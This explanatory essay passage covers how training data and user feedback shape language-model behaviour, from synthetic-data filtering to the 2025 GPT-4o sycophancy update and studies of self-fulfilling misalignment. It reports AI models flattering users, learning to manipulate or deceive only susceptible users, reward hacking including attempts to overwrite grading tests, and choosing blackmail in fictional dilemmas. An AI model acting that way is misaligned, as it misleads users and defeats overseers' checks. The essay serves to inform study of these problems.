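By 2026, developers were training language models on generated text deliberately, as well as by accident when they collected data online. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice to mix generated documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining data.

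More samples from a fitted bell curve add no information about the original distribution, but an outside check can add some. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 easy mathematics problems and 50 of 1,000 hard ones. A program that checks the answers can discard the failures, leaving training data that are better than the model's average output. But hard problems fall from half of the attempts to about 5 per cent of the data, so the filter itself removes rare material. The developer can offset this by having the model attempt each hard problem more times. At a 5 per cent success rate, twenty attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one solution.

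No program can check ethical judgement in this way, so developers often use another model as the judge. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. They measured how often a Claude model took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 generated examples that a model had judged free of such actions reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent.

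In another set of examples, Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, then rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. These examples reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent without the rewriting. Revising the generated text against a standard from outside the model made it much more useful.

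Filters can also miss traits that are not visible in the text. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can pick up a liking for owls from other models' data, and can pick up violent tendencies even when that data contains no reference to violence.

### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can affect a chatbot through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply receives a reward score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ratings have exposure bias because users can rate only the replies the model gave. They also favor replies that please the user, whether or not those replies are true or useful.

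On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

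OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how giving user ratings more weight could favour flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The candid reply has the higher total, 7.7 to 6.3, if ratings count for 10 per cent, but the flattering one leads by 7.2 to 6.8 if they count for 40 per cent. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

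Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy. In a live A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

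OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and planned an optional trial phase for some users. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

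Longer-term measures of satisfaction, such as whether users return, may also reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

Optimising models more strongly for ratings can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing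 no susceptible user. Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the study is evidence that such training can produce manipulation, but it does not measure how often this happens in real products.

### Text that predicts AI misbehaviour

Ratings affect a model late in its training, after pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from general text. That text includes science fiction about murderous machines and research papers that predict deceptive AI. According to a contested hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment, a model that learns from such text that AI systems deceive people may do so itself when it later plays the part of an AI assistant.

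*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early test that Hu, Wright and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained models on generated documents saying that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The documents contained no examples of it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while documents saying that Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. Realistic post-training, the later stages that teach a model to be a helpful assistant, removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. The researchers used far more text about reward hacking than a model's training data would normally contain.

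In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI throughout pretraining. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models learned from about 550 billion tokens. In some versions, generated documents about AI systems behaving well or badly made up about 1 per cent of the text. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, separately for scenarios that the generated documents covered and for those they did not.

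| Text about AI in training | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Normal amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Models chose bad actions less often when text about AI was removed from their training data, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, although the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing. Extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and only on the scenarios they covered. After post-training, the model trained on them chose bad actions less often than the model trained on the normal amount of text about AI, contrary to the hypothesis. The benefit of good examples lasted better. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose bad actions 9 per cent of the time,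 compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on normal text. The researchers trained each model only once, and a choice between two written options is a weak guide to what a model would do when it can act.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training matters much more than pretraining text. It cites the fading effects in Hu and colleagues' experiment and adds that one more scenario would be a tiny share of the training text. It says that if the problem proved real, developers could filter their data or add stories of well-behaved AI, and that this would be easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the risk.

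A test on a more capable model partly supports this view. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then taught it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the documents still had the expected effects, but smaller ones. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as a model with no extra documents. When the models could act as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

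Kutasov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about such training two months later. They trained a Claude model on documents about its constitution and stories of admirable AI characters, and its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. They think earlier Claude models fell back on expectations from pretraining because the blackmail test let them act through software tools, whereas their safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. Harmful behaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

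The researchers added text but removed none, so this is stronger evidence that good examples help than that existing stories do harm. The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described Claude specifically, whereas OpenAI used only fictional scenarios about AI systems.

Baines and colleagues tested how well such effects withstand later training. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. They trained a model first on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut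 this to 13 per cent, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.
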